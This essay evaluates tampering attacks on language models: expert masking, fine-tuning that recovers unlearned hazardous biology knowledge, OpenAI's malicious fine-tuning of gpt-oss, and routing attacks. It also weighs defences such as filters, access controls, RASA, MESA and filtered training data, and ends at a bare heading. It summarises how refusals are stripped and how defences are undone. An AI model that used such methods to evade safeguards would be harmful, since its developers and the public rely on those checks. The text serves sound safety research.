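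A safeguard on released weights has to work against an attacker who holds the whole model and can make unlimited attempts unobserved. The developer can't recall or fix the attacker's copy. Trained refusals don't meet that standard, as the thousands of uncensored models online show. They still affect people who use the model as released, including customers of honest hosts and people who would misuse an answer but wouldn't look for an uncensored version. A developer can reasonably claim this benefit, but not that refusals keep the model's knowledge from a determined person.

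Removing the knowledge should hold up better against masking in particular. A mask can stop an expert from producing refusals, but it can't supply facts that the remaining weights don't contain. The student would have to find those facts elsewhere or train them back in, which requires suitable data. Even training a model to resist such changes only makes them harder. For capabilities that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the developer's last reliable control is the decision to publish the weights, and how much that decision matters depends on what other published models can already do.

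### A company that unlocks a model for its own staff

Suppose a company that studies toxic chemicals licenses a closed mixture-of-experts model. The model often refuses its chemists' requests, so the developer lets the company mask the experts responsible for the refusals on an internal copy. This is technically the same change that te Lintelo and colleagues describe as an attack, but the company controls its own servers and the chemists know they are using a masked model. A security report saying that the mask makes the model answer harmful requests would only describe what the company asked for.

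The chemists need to know about side effects, since a mask can make the model worse at the subjects they ask about. The harder problem is that the developer can waive the refusals only on its own behalf. The refusals also protect people outside the company, and nobody has asked those people. Once the refusals are gone, an employee who wants to poison someone no longer has to tamper with the model to get its help.

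How much this matters depends on what he could get elsewhere. If a free uncensored model would answer his questions equally well, the internal copy adds little danger. If the licensed model knows much more chemistry than any open model, the company and the developer have created a new risk, and they should strictly limit access to the copy and log what people ask it. They don't need to defend against the masking itself, because the company chose it.

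### A host that does the same in secret

Suppose a host masks the experts without telling its customers. It has deceived them, whatever the licence allows. The school-software firm chose a model that refuses dangerous requests, but its students now have one that answers many of them. The firm has a realistic chance of finding out, because it can send harmful test requests, rerun answers on its own copy of the model or insist on attestation. None of these checks is certain to work, but using them together would force the host to evade several kinds of check.

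The host might instead sell the unlocked model quietly to customers who want it. They get what they paid for, so they have no reason to run those tests or report what they find. Only an outsider posing as a customer could expose the service, and the host can vet its buyers. If the model is GPT-OSS-20B, the buyers gain mostly convenience, since they could run an uncensored copy themselves. A host that secretly unlocked a closed model would breach its agreement with the developer and give buyers answers they might not be able to get anywhere else. To protect itself, the developer would have to decide, before handing over the weights, which hosts to trust and what hardware they must use.

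## Decide whether an unrealistic attack still works as a stress test

A developer can also run a closed model only on its own servers. If its staff are trustworthy and its servers are secure, no attacker can mask an expert or change a weight, so tampering isn't a practical threat. The developer's safety team might still run a tampering attack, because a model that breaks easily under tampering may also have weaknesses that outsiders can exploit through prompts.

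### The case for testing beyond realistic attacks

Che and colleagues argue in their paper on model tampering that a tester who only sends prompts gets a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, because its true worst behaviour may be much worse than anything he found. He can't try every prompt, since GPT-OSS-20B's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, for example, allows roughly 10¹⁰⁶ strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

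Testers can't foresee every attack, so Che and colleagues propose giving them more power than the expected attacker has. Structural engineers do something similar when they design buildings to bear several times the expected load. If a model keeps refusing even when a tester can rewrite its activations, it will probably also resist an attacker who can only write prompts.

The analogy is weak because tampering and prompting are different kinds of attack. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five because both loads push on it in the same way, but a model could withstand tampering and still fail against prompting. Only experiments can show whether tampering is the stronger attack.

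### How Che and colleagues tested it

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight dense model with 8 billion parameters. Unlearning is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, in this case hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25.

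A model can also score badly because the training has ruined it. To allow for this, they calculated an unlearning score:

$$U = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (A_0 - A)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

W is the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy, and A is its general ability, a weighted average of three tests in which MT-Bench, which tests longer written answers, counts for half. W₀ and A₀ are the values for the original model. The representation rerouting method cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

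The researchers attacked each model in eleven ways. Five were input attacks: a prompt written by hand and four automated searches for a string of text, including GCG. The unlearning methods did not include training against these five attacks, so these attacks represent ones that a developer hasn't foreseen.

The other six were tampering attacks. Two shifted the model's internal values, one at the embeddings and one at a later layer. Another pruned 15% of the weights. One fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia text ("benign" fine-tuning). The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by training only a small add-on (LoRA).

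Tampering also took little compute. By the researchers' count, a fine-tuning attack used between 1 and 16 forward passes and as many backward passes (which compute gradients), while GCG used at least 5,120 forward passes.

### What the attacks recovered

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the version of each method with the best unlearning score.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
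| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Llama) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
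| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J (later renamed K-FADE) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

No method kept accuracy below 0.36 after the strongest attack. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, came closest, but it had lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 0.78 to 0.12. Every method that left the model useful lost at least 30 points of its protection to tampering.

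Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks finished within 16 training steps, though their own list of settings includes a few runs of 25 or 50. In the most striking result, a single step of training on 64 biology texts from the set the researchers classed as non-hazardous raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless texts can hardly have taught the models hazardous biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

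Removing knowledge protects a released model from masking only if the facts are really gone, and these methods seem mostly to have hidden them.

### How well tampering tracks input attacks

To find out whether the attacks exploit related weaknesses, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of numbers. Their table showed how successful each of the 11 attacks was on each of the 65 models, and they gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three patterns would have explained about 27%.

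However, the effects of some attacks varied much more than others. In the table above, the best tampering attack raised accuracy by 8 to 47 points, and the best input attack by 1 to 14. Che and colleagues centred each column but don't mention rescaling it. If they didn't rescale, the attacks with the widest spread would dominate the analysis. Consistent with this, the strongest pattern mainly separates the two kinds of biology fine-tuning from everything else. The 89% is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than it appears.

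Direct comparisons between attacks are more informative. Models that were more vulnerable to one input attack tended to be more vulnerable to the others, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with input attacks and with one another. Shifting embeddings or activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to work better on models that were more vulnerable to prompts.

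The two kinds of biology fine-tuning were less useful as predictors, but the better of the two recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers outside the institute hadn't seen. Correlations with this private attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning were still clear.

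These results have several exceptions:

- On the institute's own test of hazardous biology, tampering results from WMDP-Bio had little predictive value once the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two tests (a correlation of 0.64).
- In a separate experiment on nine Llama models that differed in how they handled harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the best input attack on eight, but the researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks. Nine models are too few to settle the question.
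- Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs, works over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success on the nine models but generally didn't exceed it.

Prompts beat fine-tuning on only one of the nine models, an uncensored version that already complied with harmful requests. The original Llama in the table is similar, with a prompt raising its score to 0.75 and tampering only to 0.71. Neither model had much for fine-tuning to restore, so fine-tuning seems to be the stronger attack only where earlier training has suppressed something.

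The correlations also rest on less evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because each unlearning method contributed eight or nine versions that probably share its weaknesses. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

### What "conservative" means

The published paper claims in its abstract that tampering attacks can "offer conservative estimates" of how well unseen input attacks will work, but its list of contributions claims that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness". These claims conflict, because overestimating a model's robustness means underestimating the danger.

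The results support the abstract. If fine-tuning succeeds more often than prompts, a developer who uses the fine-tuning success rate as a forecast will usually overestimate how often outsiders can succeed with prompts. The developer will then think the model is less robust than it is, so the word "robustness" in the list of contributions is almost certainly a mistake for "vulnerability".

### From tampering results to input risk

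A developer who wants to use fine-tuning as a stress test for a closed model has to reason roughly like this:

1. Fine-tuning brings out a harmful behaviour at some rate, F.
2. On the models that researchers have tested, input attacks rarely did better than fine-tuning.
3. The developer's model resembles those models.
4. The input attacks that outsiders will use resemble the ones that researchers tested.
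5. Therefore outsiders will probably succeed at a rate of F or less.

Che and colleagues provide good evidence for step 2. Step 3 is harder to accept because every model in the study descends from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A much larger model that reasons before answering and uses tools may behave differently, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may have different dynamics.

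Step 4 is uncertain because nobody can test an attack that doesn't exist yet. The institute's private attack is a reasonable substitute, and it beat fine-tuning on five models instead of one. The researchers also reasonably required each input attack to use one string for every question, since a string tuned to one question might force a particular answer without bringing out any knowledge. But a real attacker can tailor the wording to each question or keep a conversation going, as Cascade does, so the five input attacks may understate what outsiders can do.

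Even if every step holds, the conclusion is useful only when F is low. Suppose the developer rejects any unlearned model whose WMDP-Bio accuracy rises above 0.50 under tampering. Seven of the eight models in the table fail, although no input attack got any of them above 0.39. TAR passes, but it lost so much fluency that hardly anyone would want to use it. The seven failures may all be false alarms if the model stays on the developer's servers, but they are genuine if the developer plans to release it, because anyone could then run the same fine-tuning.

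The size of F doesn't reliably rank models either. Tampering recovered less from RMU than from representation rerouting (0.57 versus 0.66), but prompts recovered more from RMU (0.34 versus 0.28). A developer who chose RMU because of the tampering results would have chosen the model that was weaker against prompts.

Tampering attacks whose success correlates with that of prompt attacks are more promising for comparing closed models. Che and colleagues tried to predict how well the strongest input attack on each model would work from the results of other attacks. When they used four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Including them didn't consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks. The researchers argue that these results understate the value of tampering,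 because their two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are so similar that either one already predicts the other well, whereas a truly new attack might resemble neither. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

A high tampering score for a closed model is therefore a good reason to spend more time looking for prompts that work, but by itself it is weak evidence that the model is unsafe for customers.

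### Whether this extends to routing attacks

Llama-3-8B has no router, so the study contains no routing attacks. Pruning is the most similar to expert masking, since both disable parts of the model. But the pruning method removed the weights that mattered least, while expert masking removes the parts most closely tied to refusals, so the correlation for pruning gives little reason to expect one for masking.

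A mask gives a cautious estimate of the risk from prompts only if it succeeds at least as often as the best prompts. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, F-SOUR did so on all four models, SteerMoE on two, and SAFEx on none. RouteHijack, which needs only text, also did far better than SAFEx and SteerMoE, so a developer who stress-tested with either of those two would have underestimated that risk.

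F-SOUR is a better candidate, but it may leave little margin, because RouteHijack did about as well on Qwen1.5-MoE. The two were tested with different questions and different judges, though. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the growing mask succeeded more than three times as often as Misrouter, so it may greatly overestimate the risk from prompts.

It is also unclear whether models that resist masking attacks resist input attacks. Phi-3.5-MoE resisted both masking and RouteHijack best, but Misrouter worked quite well on it. To settle this, someone would have to run one masking attack and several unseen input attacks on a few dozen mixture-of-experts models, with the same questions and judge throughout.

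Until then, fine-tuning has better support as a stress test, even for mixture-of-experts models. Masking is more useful for diagnosing how far refusals depend on a small set of experts, provided the developer also masks random experts, as te Lintelo and colleagues did, and finds much less effect. If two training methods produce equally good models, the developer might prefer the one whose refusals persist when more experts are masked, but for now it is a guess that this will help against prompts.

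### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have a more direct reason to test them with tampering attacks before release, since their users will be able to tamper with them too. But Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks.

OpenAI ran such a test before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of GPT-OSS-20B, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assume an adversary who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable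 model from scratch.

They first removed the model's refusals with a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining the model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark. They then trained the model further, giving it a web browser for biology and a terminal and browser for 264 hacking challenges.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model reached "High" capability, a threshold in its internal safety rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with open models from other developers.

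In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and training on hacking problems didn't fix either weakness.

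OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. The researchers judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and OpenAI released it.

The study is strong evidence about an adversary who uses similar methods, because OpenAI used its own best training techniques, but it isn't a true upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, that their tools were basic, and that an attacker could add back some of the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, since a series of releases that each add a little could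 together reach a dangerous level.

Their baseline relies on another form of the stress-test argument. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate the most help someone could get by jailbreaking o3. No customer could use that version, but if even a model without refusals can't help much with a biological weapon, jailbreaking the ordinary one won't help much either. This argument assumes only that removing the refusals hasn't made the model less capable, which testers can check, so it doesn't need a correlation between tampering and prompting.

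OpenAI's approach also limits what a masking result can add to a release decision. Te Lintelo and colleagues showed that masks remove most refusals from GPT-OSS-20B, but OpenAI's assessment of the larger model had already assumed that an attacker could remove all refusals. A developer who makes that assumption still needs to measure what the model can do without refusals, and a mask that lowers science scores is poorly suited to measuring this.

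Researchers still test models this way. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tampering tests, bases its harmful fine-tuning attacks on those of Che and colleagues. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who has full control over the training and wants a model that complies with harmful requests while staying fluent and useful. By that standard, a tampering attack that produces harmful but incoherent text has failed, so a stress test should report the model's general ability alongside the attack's success rate.

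### What a paper can claim

Other people can easily present a measurement as a threat. Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue, which also includes expert masking, lists Che and colleagues' findings under *Weight Tampering Unlearning Bypass*. But Che and colleagues trained 64 of the 65 unlearned models themselves for research, and fine-tuned them to learn how well unlearning works, not to report a flaw in anyone's service.

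Authors can make this confusion less likely by matching each claim to the evidence behind it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals in this model depend heavily on certain experts | A comparison with random masks of the same size |
| Masking makes a released model more dangerous | Better results than fine-tuning or an existing uncensored version |
| Outsiders can get harmful answers from a hosted model | Successful input attacks on that service |
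| A model that resists masking will resist prompts | Both kinds of attack on many models, with the same judge |
| An insider could use masking against customers | A deployment where she can mask experts, and a reason to prefer masking to simpler methods |

Te Lintelo and colleagues have the evidence for the claim in the top row, at least for GPT-OSS-20B, where random masks had much less effect. They could fairly present their success rate as a measurement on a copy they controlled, where they enlarged the mask after each refusal. If they also want to call the result a warning about hosted models, they should label that a hypothesis and name the input attack that would test it.

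## Match the defence to the adversary

Papers that measure an attack usually also propose a defence, and the defence needs a threat model as much as the attack does. A defence doesn't restrain anyone who can switch it off. A content filter on the homework helper restrains a student because he can't reach the machine it runs on, but it doesn't restrain the engineer who maintains that machine or a person who downloads GPT-OSS-20B and never installs the filter.

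### The defences tested on F-SOUR

Jiang and colleagues tried two existing defences on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both of which add text to the user's request. Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) adds a string optimised to make the model resist jailbreaks. Self-Reminder adds a plain instruction to answer responsibly. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench.

| Attack | No defence | PAT | Self-Reminder |
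| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed route for all questions, five layers | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| A separate route for each question, five layers | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| F-SOUR | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

PAT brings the fixed route down almost to the untouched model's 0.15. PAT barely affects F-SOUR, perhaps because F-SOUR searches every layer and token for a route that suits the question.

But both results assume an attacker who rewrites the router's scores and leaves the guard text alone. Anyone who can run code inside the serving process can normally change the prompt too, and deleting a string is much easier than searching for a route. Without the guard text, the success rates go back to 0.79 and 0.94, so the host can't count on the 0.16 rate against its own engineer. The rates measured with the guard text would apply to a customer whose host accepted masks in a request and then added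 the text itself, but no known service works that way.

Jiang and colleagues also propose disabling unsafe routes. They take the fixed route found by their attack, which uses six experts in each of five layers, and stop the router from picking those 30 experts. This is expert masking again, but here the deployer does it to make the model safer. They found the route on one set of questions and tested it on the other, to check that the list wasn't specific to one set.

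| Question set | Prompt attack | Before | After disabling the route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench | GCG | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| JailbreakBench | TAP | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| AdvBench | GCG | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| AdvBench | TAP | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Here the test fits the defence, because GCG and TAP attacks are both sent to the target as text and their users can't edit the host's list of disabled experts. Testing the list against F-SOUR would make no sense, because F-SOUR's user could clear it.

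But the protection is uneven, and TAP still succeeds on about half the questions. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, also falls from 56% to 52% or 51%, depending on which route the deployer disables. Jiang and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may get around the defence. If the model is public, an attacker who learned or guessed which experts were disabled could disable them in his own copy and tune his prompts against it.

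### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies serving closed models can use filters and monitors, whereas anyone can modify an open model after downloading it.

Unlike defences inside the model, an output filter checks the finished text, so it doesn't matter whether a clever prompt or a mask produced it. The filter's protection depends on where it runs. If it runs in the same process as the model, an intruder who can mask experts can probably disable it too. A filter on a machine the intruder hasn't reached will still check the answers, even if he removes every refusal from the model.

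The school-software firm could run the filter on its own servers, between the host and the students, where neither the host's engineer nor her manager could switch it off. This would give the firm some protection even from a hostile host, which a filter run by the host can't provide. The firm's filter would still miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones, such as a chemistry answer that mentions explosives.

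### Access limits and integrity checks

The host can also try to keep intruders and disloyal employees from getting the write access that masking requires. It can patch its serving software promptly, limit who can log in, and require a second person to approve any change to the code or settings. It can also compare the running software with an approved version.

These measures have two advantages over training a model to withstand masks. They don't make the students' answers worse, though they slow down repairs. And a rule that stops unapproved code from running works whether the code masks experts, removes the refusal direction or adds hidden instructions.

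Change reviews and integrity checks work only if the person they restrain doesn't control them. xAI's review process didn't stop the person who changed Grok's instructions in 2025. If the host's engineer can approve her own changes or edit the integrity check, the host has a policy but no way to enforce it on her. The check also has to cover the serving code and its settings, not only the weights file. These controls don't restrain the company as a whole, so a customer who distrusts the host needs evidence the host can't forge, such as a sound attestation report.

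### Training that repairs or spreads refusals

Retraining the model changes the weights, so the defence goes wherever the file goes. Two methods from 2026 do this for mixture-of-experts models.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that rewarding a model for refusing jailbreak prompts, as ordinary safety training does, can teach it to route those prompts to experts that already refuse. The other experts would remain as likely to comply as before, so an attacker who found a way to route prompts back to them would get an answer.

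Their method, RASA, works roughly as follows:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that succeeds.
2. For each expert, subtract the share of plain requests that activate it from the share of jailbreak prompts that do. An expert that runs on 60% of the jailbreaks and 20% of the plain requests scores 0.4.
3. Hold the router fixed and train only the high-scoring experts to refuse.
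4. Hold the experts fixed and train the router to treat jailbreak prompts like the plain requests they came from.
5. Repeat with new pairs.

To test their suspicion, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE model routed three kinds of jailbreak prompt. They then forced the retrained models to use that routing while reading the prompts. The table shows the share of harmless answers.

| Jailbreak | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
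| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlipAttack | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Much of the benefit of ordinary training depended on changed routing, but most of RASA's benefit did not. This is good evidence about how the two kinds of training work, but restoring the original routing is only one possible intervention, and an attacker would look for the most damaging one.

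Liang and colleagues aim to defend against attackers who can only send prompts. They call this setting "strictly harder" than attacks on the model's internals. It is harder for the attacker and therefore easier to defend. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which an optimiser tunes a string both to get a compliant answer and to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded on 85% of requests to the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA. The attacker needs the weights to tune the string but can then send it as a prompt, so the test is realistic for a model with public weights that runs on a hosted service. It covers only one attack on one fairly small model.

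RASA generalises less well than its near-perfect scores suggest. After RASA training on Persuasion prompts alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave no harmless answers to FlipAttack. Training on all three kinds of prompt together fixed this, and on OLMoE the result held for new harmful requests. But attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation still succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA extended to handle them.

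This training also makes models refuse more harmless questions. After training on all three jailbreaks, Qwen3 refused 24% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 5%. With ordinary safety training, the refusal rate was much higher, at 50% to 97% across the settings tested.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, try to spread refusals over more experts, so that losing a few matters less. They rank experts by how often they run on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, then give each one a cost:

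$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + a)(100 - f)^2}$$

Here f is the expert's position in the ranking, from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the least used, and a is a constant. The penalty is lowest at f = (100 − 2a)/3. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses a = 20, which puts the minimum at f = 20, a fifth of the way down the ranking. The busiest experts have little left to learn about refusing, according to Sun and colleagues, and retraining rarely used ones damages the model. MESA combines these penalties with each expert's existing workload to choose which experts to train. It then trains the router to send harmful requests to those experts and to route ordinary requests as before.

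The table compares MESA with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, and MBPP+ tests programming.

| Model | Training | Safe answers on WildJailbreak | GSM8K | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None | 43.4% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Ordinary | 77.7% | 16.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 90.9% | 66.1% | 45.6% |
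| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 75.3% | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary | 95.0% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 97.7% | 96.4% | 69.4% |

MESA preserves far more of the models' ability than ordinary fine-tuning does, though Qwen3 still loses six points in programming. MESA looks worthwhile as a defence against jailbreak prompts.

The evidence about tampering is weaker. Sun and colleagues list jailbreak prompts and direct manipulation of the routing as two attack surfaces, without distinguishing who can use each. To test manipulation of the routing, they disabled experts at random, then the five or ten experts most active on harmful requests. MESA usually stayed safer than the original model. But it hasn't been tested against an attack like te Lintelo and colleagues', which keeps enlarging its mask until the model complies.

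Sun and colleagues also ran F-SOUR against several retrained versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and report that it never succeeded against the one trained with MESA. It also had a 0% success rate against ordinary fine-tuning, so the result gives no reason to prefer MESA. A version trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was hardly safer than the original on WildJailbreak (44.1% against 43.4%), yet F-SOUR succeeded on only 22.7% of requests to it. Jiang and colleagues had reported a 94% success rate on the original. The attack may have been weaker in this rerun, or the judge may have been stricter. The researchers also probably used only some of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, since the full set would give whole percentages.

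Even a defence that scored perfectly against F-SOUR would do little to restrain someone who can run that attack, because they have full control of the model and can still download the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Liang and colleagues unintentionally show how little work it would take to undo RASA. To prove that they had repaired the right experts, they restored the original weights in only those experts, 10% to 15% of each layer, and the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%.

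### Training that resists fine-tuning

Other defences are meant to keep a model refusing after an attacker retrains it. *TamperBench* tests how well this works on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which already had such a defence. All 21 are dense models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen lines, so the results don't cover routing attacks.

Its nine attacks include fine-tuning on harmful examples, on harmless ones and on harmful examples in other languages. Three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model on harmful requests written in a jailbreak style. Another leaves the weights unchanged and alters the embeddings while the model runs. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They rated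 harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

The limit on how much ability the model may lose changes the results a good deal. Without it, full fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that weakened would be of little use to anyone planning harm.

With the limit in place, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning with prompts that set the model's goals against each other was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. The embedding attack, the only one that acts at inference time, had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Size didn't protect two larger models, which scored 0.86 and 0.93 in preliminary tests.

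The defences mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12 but badly damaged the model, as it had in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests. Before any attack, the model's MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Two of these cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more after the attacks.

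One result was better, but only under a weaker threat model. When the researchers limited the fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples, a well-tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the two defences they tuned got the score below 0.82.

An attacker who has the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps. A customer of a fine-tuning API may have to, because the deployer sets how long training runs and can screen the examples. The deployer can also add safety examples during training or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* leaves such methods out of its tests because they need central control of fine-tuning, which nobody has once the weights are public. Booster may therefore be a reasonable choice for a fine-tuning service but a poor one for an open release.

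### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a mask has nothing to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their filter first passes any document with fewer than two listed keywords, which clears about 92% of the documents with little computation. A small classifier can then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more keywords, about 8% of the main training set.

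The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times more than models protected after training could resist. By comparison, a single step of fine-tuning on harmless biology texts undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's training data. For a well-funded attacker, the computing cost would be small, and collecting suitable text would be harder. The attacker may not need to train the model, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or connected a search tool. No defence O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such material. Filtering also can't prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing threats.

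Several later studies use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took an attacker 13 times as much text as with RMU when the developer had removed individual medical tokens from the training data, but only 1.5 times as much when the developer had removed whole documents. Larger models also needed less text to recover, relative to the computation spent on training them, so results on small models may overstate how well the defence works.

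In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model to predict medical text worse, in between ordinary training steps on filtered text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model protected by filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge into chosen parameters during training, then deletes those parameters. Undoing this took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering, but the method slightly reduced the model's general knowledge.

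All of these studies judge a defence by how long fine-tuning takes to undo it, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) suggests caution with that measure. Different sets of weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to training. Rewriting some of the attention weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model made it slower to fine-tune than the strictly filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. The paper limits this conclusion to those runs and that amount of training. But anyone who has the weights can presumably rewrite them too, so a developer should check that slow recovery is due to missing knowledge and not to how the weights are arranged.

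### Which defence binds whom

The table applies the rule to each defence. The costs come from the experiments described above, where someone measured them.

| Defence | Outsider with an account | Intruder or insider at the host | Person running his own copy | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Only where he can't reach them | No | They block some harmless requests |
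| Disabled routes | Yes | No | No | 4 to 5 points on GSM8K |
| Access limits and integrity checks | They keep him out of the server but don't stop prompts | Yes, if other people control them | No | None in the answers; repairs take longer |
| RASA | Yes, mainly for jailbreaks like those in its training | No, he can restore the old experts | No | Qwen3 refuses 24% of harmless sensitive questions, up from 5% |
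| MESA | Yes, for the jailbreaks tested | No, he can load another model | No | Up to 6 points in programming on Qwen3 |
| TAR | Not its purpose | Barely | Barely | MMLU-Pro falls from 0.45 to 0.18 |
| Filtered training data | Yes, unless he supplies the information | Until he retrains or replaces the model | Until he retrains it or supplies the information | The model knows less about the filtered subject |

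Only the defence in the last row offers much protection against a person running his own copy of the model. The developer has to choose it before training begins, so a host that downloads a finished model can't add it.

### What a wrong threat model costs

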